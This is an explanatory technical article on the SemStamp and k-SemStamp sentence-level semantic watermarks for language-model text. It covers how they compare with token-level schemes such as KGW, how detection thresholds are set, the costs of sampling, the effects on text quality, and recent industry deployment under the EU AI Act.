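# SemStamp and k-SemStamp: sentence-level semantic watermarks for text from language models

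## Why paraphrasing weakens token-level watermarks

SemStamp and k-SemStamp watermark text from language models by hiding a signal that readers do not notice but a detector can find. Both put the signal in the meaning of whole sentences, so it may survive when someone rewords the text. Hou, Zhang and colleagues released SemStamp as a preprint in 2023 and presented it in June 2024 at NAACL, a large computational-linguistics conference. The ten authors worked at the University of Washington, Johns Hopkins University, Xi'an Jiaotong University, MIT and Tencent AI Lab. A second paper led by Hou, in the Findings of ACL 2024, introduced k-SemStamp, which divides up the space of meanings differently.

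SemStamp and k-SemStamp address paraphrasing. Most earlier watermarks for language models are encoded in the choice of individual words, which a paraphrasing tool can easily replace.

### How a model writes, and what a watermark adds

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its vocabulary typically holds tens of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a "logit", for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks one token. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Often several tokens would work about equally well, and readers rarely care which one is drawn. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey".

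To watermark text, the provider ties the model's random word choices to a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can later check whether the words fit the resulting pattern.

Software that tries to recognise AI text without a watermark key relies on habits of phrasing, such as (in Anthropic's example) frequent use of the word "quietly". Human writers can share those habits and new models can lose them, so error rates measured on one set of texts may not apply to another. With a watermark, the provider knows how often the pattern should appear by chance in text written without the key, which gives the detector a baseline. However, the detector can only estimate whether that provider's model helped produce a text. It cannot confirm that a human wrote the text or recognise another company's model.

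### Green and red lists

The best-known token-level watermark is the one that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, usually called KGW. It is the main baseline in both SemStamp papers. At each step of generation it works like this:

1. A hash function turns the previous token into a number, which serves as the seed for a pseudorandom generator.
2. The generator splits the whole vocabulary into a "green list", holding a share γ of the tokens, and a "red list" with the rest.
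3. KGW adds a fixed bonus δ to the logit of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token as usual, now with the odds tilted towards green.

The same previous token always produces the same split, so the detector can rebuild every list later.

The bonus multiplies the odds of drawing a green token by e^δ. If γ is 0.25, δ is 2, and the green tokens would hold 25% of the probability without the watermark, the bonus multiplies their odds by about 7.4 and raises their share to about 71%. The effect is much smaller where one continuation dominates. If a single red token holds 99% of the probability, it still holds about 93% after the bonus. That is desirable after "2 + 2 =", but it leaves almost no signal there. The bonus also changes the model's probabilities directly, and Hou and colleagues count the resulting risk to text quality as a second drawback of KGW, alongside its fragility.

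The detector does not need the language model at all. It goes through a suspect text, rebuilds the green list at each position from the token before it, and counts how many tokens are green. It then computes a z-score:

$$z = \frac{\text{hits} - \gamma n}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)\,n}}$$

Here "hits" is the number of green tokens, n is the number of tokens tested, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Each token in unwatermarked text should be green with probability γ, so the number of hits expected by chance is γn. The denominator is the standard deviation of the number of hits in such text, if the positions are independent. The z-score measures how many standard deviations the number of hits is above the number expected by chance.

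With γ = 0.25, a 200-token text would have an average of 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If 71% of the tokens are green, the text has 142 green tokens and a z-score of about 15. Human text should score near zero. SemStamp and k-SemStamp use the same test as KGW but count sentences instead of tokens.

### Measuring a detector

The provider still has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text. A human text that gets flagged is a false positive. Researchers usually score a sample of human texts, set the threshold so that only 1% (or 5%) of them exceed it, and report the share of watermarked texts that exceed it, called the detection rate at 1% (or 5%) false positives. Even 1% is a lot in some uses, since a university that checked 10,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about 100.

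A second measure, AUC (the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate), summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation. AUC can be high even when a detector misses most watermarked texts at a strict threshold. In one of Hou and colleagues' tests on paraphrased text, KGW has an AUC of 82.8% but detects only 17.4% of watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate.

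Perplexity is the usual automatic measure of text quality. A reference model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is usually taken to mean more fluent text, though dull and repetitive text also scores low. Hou and colleagues used OPT-2.7B, a small open model from Meta, as the reference model and generated the text with a version of the smaller OPT-1.3B.

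### What one changed word does

Take the sentence "The committee approved the budget on Monday." Suppose KGW produced it, and that "approved" and the "the" after it were both green. An editor now replaces "approved" with "passed". Each test involves a pair of neighbouring tokens, the first of which seeds the list for the second:

| Pair before the edit | Pair after the edit | Effect on the test |
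|---|---|---|
| committee → approved | committee → passed | Same list, new token: green only by chance |
| approved → the | passed → the | Same token, new list: green only by chance |
| the → budget | the → budget | No change |

The editor changed one word but reset two tests, including the one on "the", which stayed the same. With γ = 0.25, the expected number of green tokens at those two positions drops from 2 to 0.5. Some edits will turn a red token green by chance, but on average each reset pulls the green share back towards γ and the z-score towards zero.

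A hit therefore survives reliably only if both tokens in its pair survive side by side. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random in the 200-token text with 71% green tokens, roughly 56% of the neighbouring pairs remain intact. The green share falls to about 51% and the z-score drops from 15 to about 8.5, which is still overwhelming evidence of a watermark. A thorough paraphrase that leaves only a fifth of the pairs intact lowers the green share to about 34% and the z-score to about 3. A 50-token passage treated the same way scores about 1.5, which is too low to distinguish from ordinary variation in human text at a 1% false-positive rate. These estimates favour the watermark because they assume a text with plenty of free word choices throughout.

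Hou and colleagues built an attack that exploits this dependence by choosing, from many candidate paraphrases, the one that shares the fewest pairs of neighbouring tokens with the original. Versions of KGW that hash a longer window of preceding tokens are even more vulnerable, because changing one token reseeds the lists for several later tokens.

An obvious repair is to stop reseeding and use one fixed green list for the entire text. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, describe a scheme by Zhao and colleagues, Unigram, that does this. Changing "approved" then loses at most the hit on "approved" itself. Zhao and colleagues proved that each edit can shift the score only by a bounded amount, so for text with enough freedom of word choice, the number of edits needed to escape detection grows in proportion to the length.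 This is an improvement, but it doesn't help enough against a paraphrasing model that rewords everything, because the number of edits it makes also grows in proportion to the length.

### What providers deploy

The watermarks now in commercial use also work through word choices. Google's Gemini models use a token-level method called SynthID-Text, and on 14 August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would use a version of it. KGW adds a fixed bonus to a list of words, whereas SynthID-Text uses the key and the few preceding words to determine the "random" numbers that settle each choice. This is meant to leave the overall probabilities unchanged. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind tested the method on live Gemini traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But because each choice still depends on the preceding words,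 changing one word can also spoil the evidence from the words after it.

Anthropic has since carried out the plan. Its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, and the marking applies worldwide. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes the default sampling settings. The detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers. According to the page, heavy editing, paraphrasing and translation are among the reasons a Claude text may carry no detectable mark.

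OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI planned to add its own method, textGrain, to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks, and to leave it off by default elsewhere. On psychology texts, at a target of 1% false positives, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was substantially worse on mathematical text, which allows fewer word choices. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%, far worse than the rough KGW calculation above would suggest, so that calculation should not be read as a forecast for deployed systems.

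European law prompted all of these launches. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a machine-detectable form. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, with a transition until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. The code is voluntary, and signing it is one way for companies to show compliance. According to the Commission, it had 266 signatories by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

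The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) commits signatories to putting an imperceptible watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Plain text cannot carry metadata the way an image file can, so the watermark is the only mark required for text. Forensic detection, the code's term for detection without a planted mark, is optional because the drafters did not consider it mature enough. The code lists paraphrasing and repeated translation among the ordinary operations that a mark should withstand, but only "to the extent technically feasible". It does not specify how much robustness is enough, and companies may test against internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Providers may also restrict access to text detectors for now, on the ground that the results may mislead.

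### Moving the mark from words to meaning

Hou and colleagues start from the premise that rewording changes a sentence's tokens but mostly keeps its meaning. "On Monday the panel passed the spending plan" means much the same as the sentence about the committee. The only neighbouring words the sentences share are "on Monday", and many models use different tokens for "On" and "on". Almost none of the watermark would be left for a KGW detector to count.

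To use meaning as the carrier, a program needs some way to measure it. A sentence encoder is a model that turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, its embedding, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions (768 in SemStamp). Its developers train it so that sentences with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows u and v:

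$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The two sentences about the budget should score close to 1, even though they share so few words.

SemStamp divides the space of sentence embeddings into regions and has the model resample each sentence until its embedding falls in a permitted one. A paraphrase then leaves the watermark intact as long as the new embedding stays in the same region as the old. Whether it does has to be tested, because every rewording moves the embedding a little and the encoder measures meaning imperfectly, so even a faithful paraphrase can cross a boundary. The premise also applies only to sentences reworded one at a time. As Diaa and colleagues point out, someone who rewrites a whole passage can merge, split or reorder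 sentences. The detector then embeds different units, or tests them in a different context, even though the content is the same.

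## Marking a text and reading the mark

A provider sets up either scheme once by training a sentence encoder and dividing the embedding space into regions. The language model then writes one sentence at a time, following a rule based on those regions, and a detector can later check any text against the same rule.

### Training the encoder

A standard encoder places sentences with similar meanings near each other, but here a paraphrase has to land in the same region as the original, which is a stricter demand. Hou and colleagues started from Sentence-BERT, a widely used open encoder, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on paraphrases. They took 8,000 paragraphs from RealNews, a collection of news articles, and reworded them with Pegasus, an off-the-shelf paraphrasing model. Each training example consists of a sentence s, its paraphrase t, and a random unrelated sentence t′ from the same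 collection. The training minimises this loss, summed over all the examples:

$$\max\{\,0.8 - \cos(s,t) + \cos(s,t'),\ 0\,\}$$

The loss uses cosine similarity between sentence embeddings. It falls as a sentence becomes more similar to its paraphrase than to the unrelated sentence, and reaches zero when the gap between the two similarities is 0.8. Suppose the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 to the original and the unrelated sentence has 0.3. The gap is 0.6 and the loss is 0.2, so training pulls the paraphrase closer, pushes the unrelated sentence away, or both. If the unrelated sentence were at 0.05, the loss would be zero and the example would not affect training.

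This loss brings paraphrases closer to their originals without referring to regions, so it makes a paraphrase more likely to fall in the same region as its original but doesn't guarantee it. All the training paraphrases came from Pegasus, so a separate test is needed to show whether the encoder works equally well on other paraphrasers' changes. k-SemStamp uses the same training method, with one encoder for news and another for book summaries.

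### Dividing the space

SemStamp divides the 768-dimensional embedding space with random hyperplanes, a technique called locality-sensitive hashing. At setup, the provider draws d random directions. Each direction defines a hyperplane through the origin, perpendicular to it, which cuts the space in two. A sentence gets a 1 for that hyperplane if the dot product of its embedding and the direction is positive, and a 0 otherwise. The d bits form the sentence's signature, and all embeddings with the same signature make up one region. The default, d = 3, gives 2³ = 8 regions, from 000 to 111.

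Similar sentences usually get the same signature, but a plane can pass between them. *Beyond Semantic Narrowing* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a random plane separates two embeddings as the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Two sentences with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are about 26 degrees apart, so each plane has a 14% chance of separating them. The chance that at least one of three planes does so is about 37%, which is high for sentences that mean nearly the same thing.

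The provider draws the planes without looking at any text, which is a weakness. In *k-SEMSTAMP*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replace the planes with regions fitted to sentences from the domain in which the model will write, such as news. They embed a large sample of these sentences and group the embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts with K trial centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. The provider saves the final centres, called centroids. A new sentence belongs to the region of the centroid nearest to its embedding.

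In k-SemStamp, the boundaries lie midway between neighbouring centroids. If court reports form one clump of embeddings and football reports another, the boundary will tend to run through the gap between them, whereas a random plane could cut through either clump. Clusters therefore separate similar sentences less often than random planes do. They still separate some, because eight clusters have to cover the whole domain and k-means has to draw boundaries even where the sentences are spread evenly. The provider also has to know the domain in advance.

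The k in k-SemStamp is the number of clusters, which is eight by default to match SemStamp. In the published algorithm, each sentence belongs to exactly one region, the one with the nearest centroid. *SAMark* (2026), a paper on a later semantic watermark, incorrectly describes the scheme as sampling from the "k nearest-neighbor partitions".

### Choosing the valid regions

Before each new sentence, the provider's software determines which regions are valid. It multiplies the preceding sentence's region number by a large secret prime and uses the product to seed a pseudorandom generator. SemStamp gets the region number by reading the signature as a binary number, so 101 is region 5. The generator picks a share γ of the regions as valid and blocks the rest. With eight regions and γ = 0.25, two are valid and six are blocked.

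The watermark works like KGW's, but with sentences in place of tokens. Its seed is harder to change, because rewording a sentence alters the next valid set only if the sentence moves to another region.

The seed depends only on the preceding region, so there are eight possible seeds. The whole rule fits in a table with eight rows, one for each preceding region, and each row lists two valid regions. Of the 64 possible pairs of consecutive regions, 16 count as hits. The table is the same for every text the provider marks with the same key.

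### Sampling until a sentence fits

The language model now writes a candidate for the next sentence, with its token probabilities unchanged. The candidate is complete when the model produces a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or comma. The software embeds the candidate and finds its region. If the region is blocked, the software discards the candidate and the model tries again from the same point.

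A candidate in a valid region must also keep a minimum distance, the margin m, from the region's boundaries. Hou and colleagues added this condition because they found that fine-tuning the encoder did not by itself keep paraphrases in the right region often enough. SemStamp's rule is

$$\min_{i=1,\dots,d} |\cos(n_i, v)| > m, \qquad m = 0.02$$

where v is the embedding of the candidate and n_i is the random direction that defines plane i. The cosine is zero for an embedding that lies exactly on the plane, so the rule rejects candidates within about 1.1 degrees of any plane. This is stricter than it sounds. In 768 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle, so a great many embeddings lie close to any given plane. If embeddings pointed in all directions equally often, about 42% would be too close to a given plane, and about 80% would be too close to at least one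 of the three. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, so these figures are only a rough guide.

k-SemStamp has no planes to measure from, so it compares centroids:

$$d_{\cos}(v, c_q) < \min_{i \neq q} d_{\cos}(v, c_i) - m, \qquad m = 0.035$$

Here c_q is the nearest centroid, the c_i are the other centroids, and d_cos is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The candidate's similarity to c_q must exceed its similarity to every other centroid by more than 0.035. A candidate with similarities of 0.62 and 0.60 to its two nearest centroids fails, and one with 0.62 and 0.55 passes. The margins of 0.035 and 0.02 measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

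Here is a made-up example with SemStamp. The text so far ends with "The committee approved the budget on Monday", which falls in region 5. Suppose that the seed from region 5 makes regions 2 and 7 valid. The model might then produce these candidates:

| Candidate | Region | Cosine distance from the nearest plane | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents called the cuts reckless. | 4 | 0.04 | Rejected: blocked region |
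| The vote was nine to four. | 7 | 0.01 | Rejected: valid region, but inside the margin |
| It sets aside more money for road repairs. | 2 | 0.03 | Accepted |

The model continues from the sentence about road repairs, which is in region 2. That region gives a new seed, which makes, say, regions 0 and 5 valid. The next candidate, "Work will begin in the spring", falls in region 5 and meets the margin requirement, so the software accepts it immediately. For the following sentence, regions 2 and 7 are valid again, because the preceding sentence is in region 5, as before.

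Both schemes cap the number of candidates the model can try for each sentence and keep the last one if none meets the conditions. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, ran k-SemStamp with a cap of 100 and reached it at 2.1% of sentence positions. If every candidate had even a 10% chance of acceptance, only about 3 positions in 100,000 would reach the cap. The chance must therefore vary a lot with context, and after some sentences nearly every likely continuation falls in a blocked region or too near a boundary. Sun and colleagues sampled 300 ordinary continuations of one difficult prompt, and only two met k-SemStamp's conditions. At that rate, about half of all runs of 100 tries would find no acceptable candidate.

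### Detecting the mark

The detector receives a text and does the following:

1. It splits the text into sentences.
2. It embeds each sentence and finds its region.
3. From the second sentence on, it rebuilds the valid set from the region of the sentence before and checks whether the current sentence falls in it. If so, the sentence is a hit.
4. It converts the number of hits into a z-score, with the same formula as KGW, and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold.

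In the example, the detector finds the budget sentence in region 5, which makes regions 2 and 7 valid. The sentence about road repairs is in region 2, so it is a hit. Region 2 makes regions 0 and 5 valid, and the sentence about spring is in one of them, so it is also a hit. The detector doesn't apply the margin, so a sentence just inside a valid region counts as much as one at its centre.

The budget sentence itself gets no score, because the detector has nothing to seed its valid set from. During generation, the prompt supplied the seed for the first sentence, but the detector normally sees only the output. A text with 13 sentences therefore has 12 scored ones. (The published k-SemStamp algorithm nevertheless puts all 13 into the z-score formula, which lowers a perfect score from 6.0 to 5.6. A threshold calibrated with the same formula absorbs most of the difference.)

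The detector first has to split the text into the same units that the model wrote. Hou and colleagues split their news and book texts with a tool from NLTK, a Python library for processing language. That tool doesn't normally break sentences at commas, but during generation a comma ends a candidate. If the detector uses the NLTK splitter, a fragment such as "After a long debate," which the software accepted on its own, gets joined to the words that follow. The software never tested that combined unit, so it may or may not be a hit.

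The detector needs the encoder, the planes or centroids, the prime and γ, but not the prompt or the language model, so a provider could still run it after retiring the model that generated the text. By contrast, the detector for PMark, a later semantic watermark that Diaa and colleagues also tested, has to query the model for new candidates at every sentence to reconstruct the boundaries. Detection is also fast. In the k-SemStamp test by Schäfer and colleagues, it took about 0.06 seconds per text, while generation took 57 seconds.

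### What has to stay secret

Diaa and colleagues treat the fine-tuned encoder, the planes or centroids, and the prime as the provider's secret key. The algorithm can be public. The SemStamp team publicly released an encoder, which Diaa and colleagues used in their experiments, but a provider that wanted a secret encoder would have to train its own.

According to Hou and colleagues, this secrecy protects SemStamp from an attack that defeats Unigram, the token-level scheme with one fixed green list. An attacker with access to Unigram's detector can submit each word of the vocabulary, repeated many times, and recover the whole list. An attacker on SemStamp wouldn't know which region a test sentence falls in, and the valid regions change from sentence to sentence.

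Diaa and colleagues are less convinced that changing the regions protects the watermark. They argue that an attacker who collected enough marked texts could still work out the rule, as other researchers have done with token-level watermarks. With only eight regions, the attacker would need to learn a table of 64 entries instead of a list of eight, which takes more data but is the same kind of problem. Their argument seems right for an attacker who can group sentences by region, though doing that without the encoder would be a substantial task.

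### From hits to a verdict

In a text with 12 scored sentences and γ = 0.25, chance alone would give 3 hits on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If all 12 sentences are hits, the z-score is (12 − 3) / 1.5 = 6. If editing leaves only 7 hits, the z-score drops to 2.67, and with 6 hits it drops to 2.0.

Whether 2.67 is enough depends on the threshold. The textbook thresholds for a normal distribution are 1.64 for a 5% false positive rate and 2.33 for 1%, but they assume many independent tests. With only twelve sentences, the score moves in jumps of 0.67. Sentences in human writing also aren't independent. Consecutive sentences on one subject may fall in the same region, and if the secret table happens to list that region as valid after itself, each repeat counts as a hit by chance.

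Both SemStamp papers therefore calibrate the threshold on human texts instead of using the textbook values. Diaa and colleagues did the same with 1,024 news documents, cut to match the marked texts in length. For SemStamp, they arrived at thresholds of 2.12 (5% false positives) and 2.84 (1%). For k-SemStamp, the thresholds were 1.76 and 2.84. Applied to the 12-sentence text, they give these verdicts:

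| Hits out of 12 | z-score | Chance of at least this many hits if sentences were independent | SemStamp | k-SemStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.00 | 5.4% | Not flagged | Flagged at 5% only |
| 7 | 2.67 | 1.4% | Flagged at 5% only | Flagged at 5% only |
| 8 | 3.33 | 0.3% | Flagged at 5% and 1% | Flagged at 5% and 1% |
| 12 | 6.00 | 1 in 17 million | Flagged at 5% and 1% | Flagged at 5% and 1% |

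A single sentence can change whether a text is judged to be watermarked. The 1% thresholds are given to two decimal places but are less certain than that, since 1% of 1,024 documents is about ten. They apply to English news of a certain length, and a provider would have to recalibrate them for other kinds of text.

The watermark is harder to detect in short texts. With γ = 0.25, the maximum z-score for n scored sentences is √(3n). A three-sentence text has two scored sentences and a maximum of 2.45, so neither scheme can flag it at the 1% thresholds above, even if nobody has edited it. A 200-token passage with sentences of about 20 tokens has nine scored sentences and a maximum of 5.2, and at least six of the nine must be hits to clear 2.84. KGW gets about 200 tests from the same passage.

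Sentence length therefore strongly affects detection. For their experiments, Hou and colleagues fine-tuned the language model to write shorter sentences, which gives the detector more units per passage. Ordinary model output can contain fewer. One marked news passage that Diaa and colleagues print contains an embedded tweet and several long sentences, and the detector found only five units in it. The first supplied the seed and the other four were all hits, for a z-score of 3.46, the highest that four sentences can give. If one of the four had missed, the score would have been 2.31, too low to flag at 1%.

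## Choosing the settings: sampling cost and text quality

A provider has to choose the number of regions, the valid ratio γ, the margin and the maximum number of candidate sentences. These settings determine how many sentences the model writes for each one it keeps, how easily a paraphrase moves a sentence out of a valid region, and how much the watermarked text differs from what the model would otherwise have written.

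### Number of regions

Hou and colleagues tested SemStamp with different numbers of hyperplanes and no margin, so a sentence was rejected only if it fell in a blocked region. They also measured how many paraphrases kept the original sentence's signature.

| Hyperplanes (d) | Regions | Draws per sentence | Paraphrases that kept their signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5.26 | 72.0% |
| 4 | 16 | 4.53 | 66.6% |
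| 8 | 256 | 4.26 | 50.8% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 4.14 | 33.5% |

More planes make smaller regions, so a small shift in meaning is more likely to cross a boundary. Each hit depends on the regions of both the sentence and the one before it, so one crossing can remove two hits. Suppose every paraphrase that leaves its region lands in another at random. A reworded text that started with 12 hits out of 12 would then have about 7 with 3 planes (d = 3) and about 4 with 16 planes (d = 16), while chance alone would give 3. That is a large loss in exchange for saving one draw per sentence, and Hou and colleagues chose d = 3.

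They also suggest that a small d protects text quality, because larger regions constrain the model less. This seems so incomplete that it is backwards. A quarter of the regions are valid at any d. With thousands of small regions, the valid ones are scattered across all subjects, so about a quarter of the likely continuations will be valid at almost any point in a text. With eight large regions, the two valid ones may cover most of the likely continuations or hardly any.

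### Why it takes more than four draws

On average over random keys, the valid regions hold a quarter of the model's probability. If they always held exactly a quarter, the average number of draws would be 1/γ = 4. The actual average is higher because the share varies, and a smaller share adds more draws than a larger share saves.

In an invented example with only four regions, the model's next sentence falls in them with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the key makes one region valid at random. If the most likely region is valid, the model needs 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 draws on average. If one of the others is valid, it needs 10. The overall average is (1.4 + 10 + 10 + 10)/4 ≈ 7.9 draws, nearly twice the 4 it would need if the regions were equally likely.

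Watermarking also changes which sentences appear. The software samples until a sentence falls in the valid region, and each region is valid a quarter of the time. The common region's share of next sentences therefore drops from 70% to 25%, and each rare region's share rises from 10% to 25%. If the common region holds the obvious continuations and the others hold digressions, 75% of watermarked texts digress at this point instead of 30%.

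Huo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PMARK*, prove the general result. Suppose there are M regions, of which g are valid. Let q(S) be the probability that the model's next sentence falls somewhere in the valid set S. Averaged over all possible valid sets, the watermark multiplies the probability of every sentence in region u by

$$A(u) = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{g}} \sum_{S \ni u} \frac{1}{q(S)}$$

where the sum covers every valid set that includes u. In the four-region example, the multiplier is 0.36 for the common region and 2.5 for the rare ones. Swapping a less likely region for a more likely one raises q(S) and lowers 1/q(S), so the more likely region always gets the smaller multiplier. The multipliers can therefore all equal 1 only if all the regions are equally likely. Ordinary writing will rarely satisfy that condition, since most sentences that could follow one about a trial are also about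 the trial.

The proof doesn't account for the margin, which adds further distortion by excluding sentences near the region boundaries. Averaging over keys also understates the distortion in practice, because a provider uses one key for many texts. Someone who asks the same question repeatedly gets first sentences from the same two regions every time.

### The valid ratio

With a smaller γ, fewer hits occur by chance, so each hit is stronger evidence, but sampling takes more draws. The last column below comes from the binomial distribution and assumes independent sentences.

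| γ | Valid regions out of 8 | Fewest possible draws on average | Hits out of 12 needed for less than a 1% probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 8 | 6 |

At γ = 0.5, a text with 12 hits could lose only one before its watermark became doubtful. At 0.125 it could lose six, but with only one valid region, the model would more often fail to produce a suitable sentence. Hou and colleagues took 0.25 from KGW, whose developers had found that longer green lists lower the z-score. A γ of 0.25 looks like a sensible compromise for texts of this length. A provider that marked only long documents could use a larger value.

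### The margin and the cap

Hou and colleagues found that a larger margin keeps more paraphrases in the valid region, with or without the fine-tuned encoder. They chose a margin of 0.02 for SemStamp as a workable balance between robustness to paraphrasing and sampling speed.

The margin adds more draws than any other setting. With three planes, it raises SemStamp's average from 5.26 draws to between 13.8 and 20.9. It also makes large numbers of planes impractical, because a candidate's embedding must fall outside the margin around every plane. If embeddings were evenly spread, about a fifth would meet this requirement with three planes at this margin, but only 1.3% would with eight. Generating one sentence with eight planes would take hundreds of draws.

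In the k-SemStamp paper, Hou and colleagues compared the two schemes on BookSum, a collection of book summaries. SemStamp needed 20.9 candidates per sentence and k-SemStamp needed 13.3. The researchers attribute about 80.7% of SemStamp's rejections to the margin, or roughly 16 of 20 per sentence, and 42.0% of k-SemStamp's, or roughly 5 of 12. They explain the lower share by saying that fewer of k-SemStamp's candidates fall near a boundary between clusters.

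Blocked regions account for the remaining rejections, about 4 candidates per sentence in SemStamp and 7 in k-SemStamp. If both figures were counted the same way, k-SemStamp's whole saving comes from the margin, and its candidates land in allowed regions less often. One likely reason is that clusters follow subject matter, so a passage on one subject keeps producing candidates in the same few clusters. By Huo and colleagues' theorem, such an uneven spread of candidates across regions also distorts the text more.

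A low cap on draws saves computation but produces fewer hits, because if the software keeps the last candidate without checking it, that candidate is a hit only by chance. The cap also affects the reported average number of draws per sentence. In Schäfer and colleagues' k-SemStamp run, 2.1% of positions reached the cap of 100, and these alone added 2.1 draws to the average.

### What researchers measured

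| Source | Conditions | SemStamp | k-SemStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, SemStamp paper | OPT-1.3B; draws per sentence | 13.8 and 20.9 | – |
| Hou and colleagues, k-SemStamp paper | OPT-1.3B, book summaries; draws per sentence | 20.9 | 13.3 |
| Diaa and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, news, cap of 64; draws per sentence | 8.8 | 4.9 |
| Huo and colleagues | Cap of 100; tokens generated per sentence | 1,694 | 247 |

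For the same settings, the SemStamp paper reports 13.8 draws in its analysis and a slowdown by a factor of 20.9 in its discussion of limitations. The second figure matches the later one for book summaries, so the first may come from news, but the paper does not explain the difference.

The rows are not directly comparable. Diaa and colleagues used a larger and newer model, and sampling reaches a valid region sooner when a model's continuations are more varied. Their cap of 64 also cuts off the longest searches. Some draws in the original SemStamp experiments were fragments that ended at a comma. Huo and colleagues counted tokens rather than tries, and the token count also depends on sentence length.

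Their figure of 1,694 tokens is also doubtful as an estimate of what SemStamp needs. It corresponds to 99.3 tokens generated for every token kept, compared with 13.3 for k-SemStamp. With a cap of 100 candidates per sentence, this suggests SemStamp used nearly its whole allowance on almost every sentence. If most sentences had failed every try, few would carry the watermark, yet the same researchers detected SemStamp reliably in unedited text. Perhaps their program generated all 100 candidates before choosing one.

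k-SemStamp is cheaper in every comparison, by 36% in Hou and colleagues' test and 44% in Diaa and colleagues'. It is still expensive next to a token-level watermark, which generates each token once. For a 200-token passage, 4.9 draws per sentence means generating about 1,000 tokens, and 20.9 means about 4,200. Schäfer and colleagues found that k-SemStamp took about twelve times as long as DEW, their own watermark, which works at the token level.

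Hou and colleagues point out that a provider could shorten the wait by generating candidates in batches. All candidates for a sentence continue the same text, so a server can process that text once and write many continuations in parallel. This uses more memory and usually more computation than generating candidates one at a time, because the server finishes the whole batch even if an early candidate is acceptable. If every candidate had a 1 in 20.9 chance of acceptance, batches of 16 would use about 29 candidates per sentence instead of 20.9. Batches for different sentences still have to run one after another, since each sentence depends on the one before.

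### Text quality

Within each candidate, the model chooses its words as usual, and this shows in the perplexity scores. These are Hou and colleagues' results from the two papers:

| Text | Perplexity, book summaries | Perplexity, news |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 11.89 | 10.02 |
| KGW | 14.92 | 12.17 |
| SemStamp | 12.49 | 10.20 |
| k-SemStamp | 11.82 | – |

KGW raised perplexity by 25% on book summaries and 21% on news. SemStamp raised it by 5% and 2%, and k-SemStamp left it almost unchanged. Two measures of variety, one for three-word sequences and one for meanings, also stayed close to their values for unmarked text. Hou and colleagues concluded that both schemes preserve quality.

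Perplexity can't answer the question because it doesn't measure whether the model produces different kinds of text in the right proportions. In the four-region example, the model now digresses far too often, but every digression could still be a fluent sentence with a good score. Repetitive text can also score well, because repetition lowers perplexity.

Diaa and colleagues measured quality more directly in 2026. They generated continuations of 1,024 news prompts with Llama-3.1-8B and had another model, Qwen3-32B, rate each one from 0 to 5 for fluency, coherence, relevance and informativeness. The combined score, which they call fidelity, runs from 0 to 100%. They also counted repeated three-word sequences and duplicate sentences:

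| Text | Fidelity | Perplexity | Repeated three-word sequences | Duplicate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 84.9% | – | – | – |
| SemStamp | 80.4% | 6.16 | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| k-SemStamp | 80.6% | 6.25 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| PMark | 86.0% | 6.26 | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| SemStamp variant with the same valid regions throughout | 72.7% | 5.35 | 15.7% | 12.4% |

Text marked with SemStamp or k-SemStamp scores more than four points lower on fidelity than unmarked text, and neither method's 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of unmarked text. Coherence and relevance fall by 5 to 5.5 points, but fluency falls by only 3 to 3.5. This is roughly what one would expect, since the methods restrict what the next sentence can be about but not how it is worded. A language model rated both the marked and unmarked text, and its ratings may not match human judgments.

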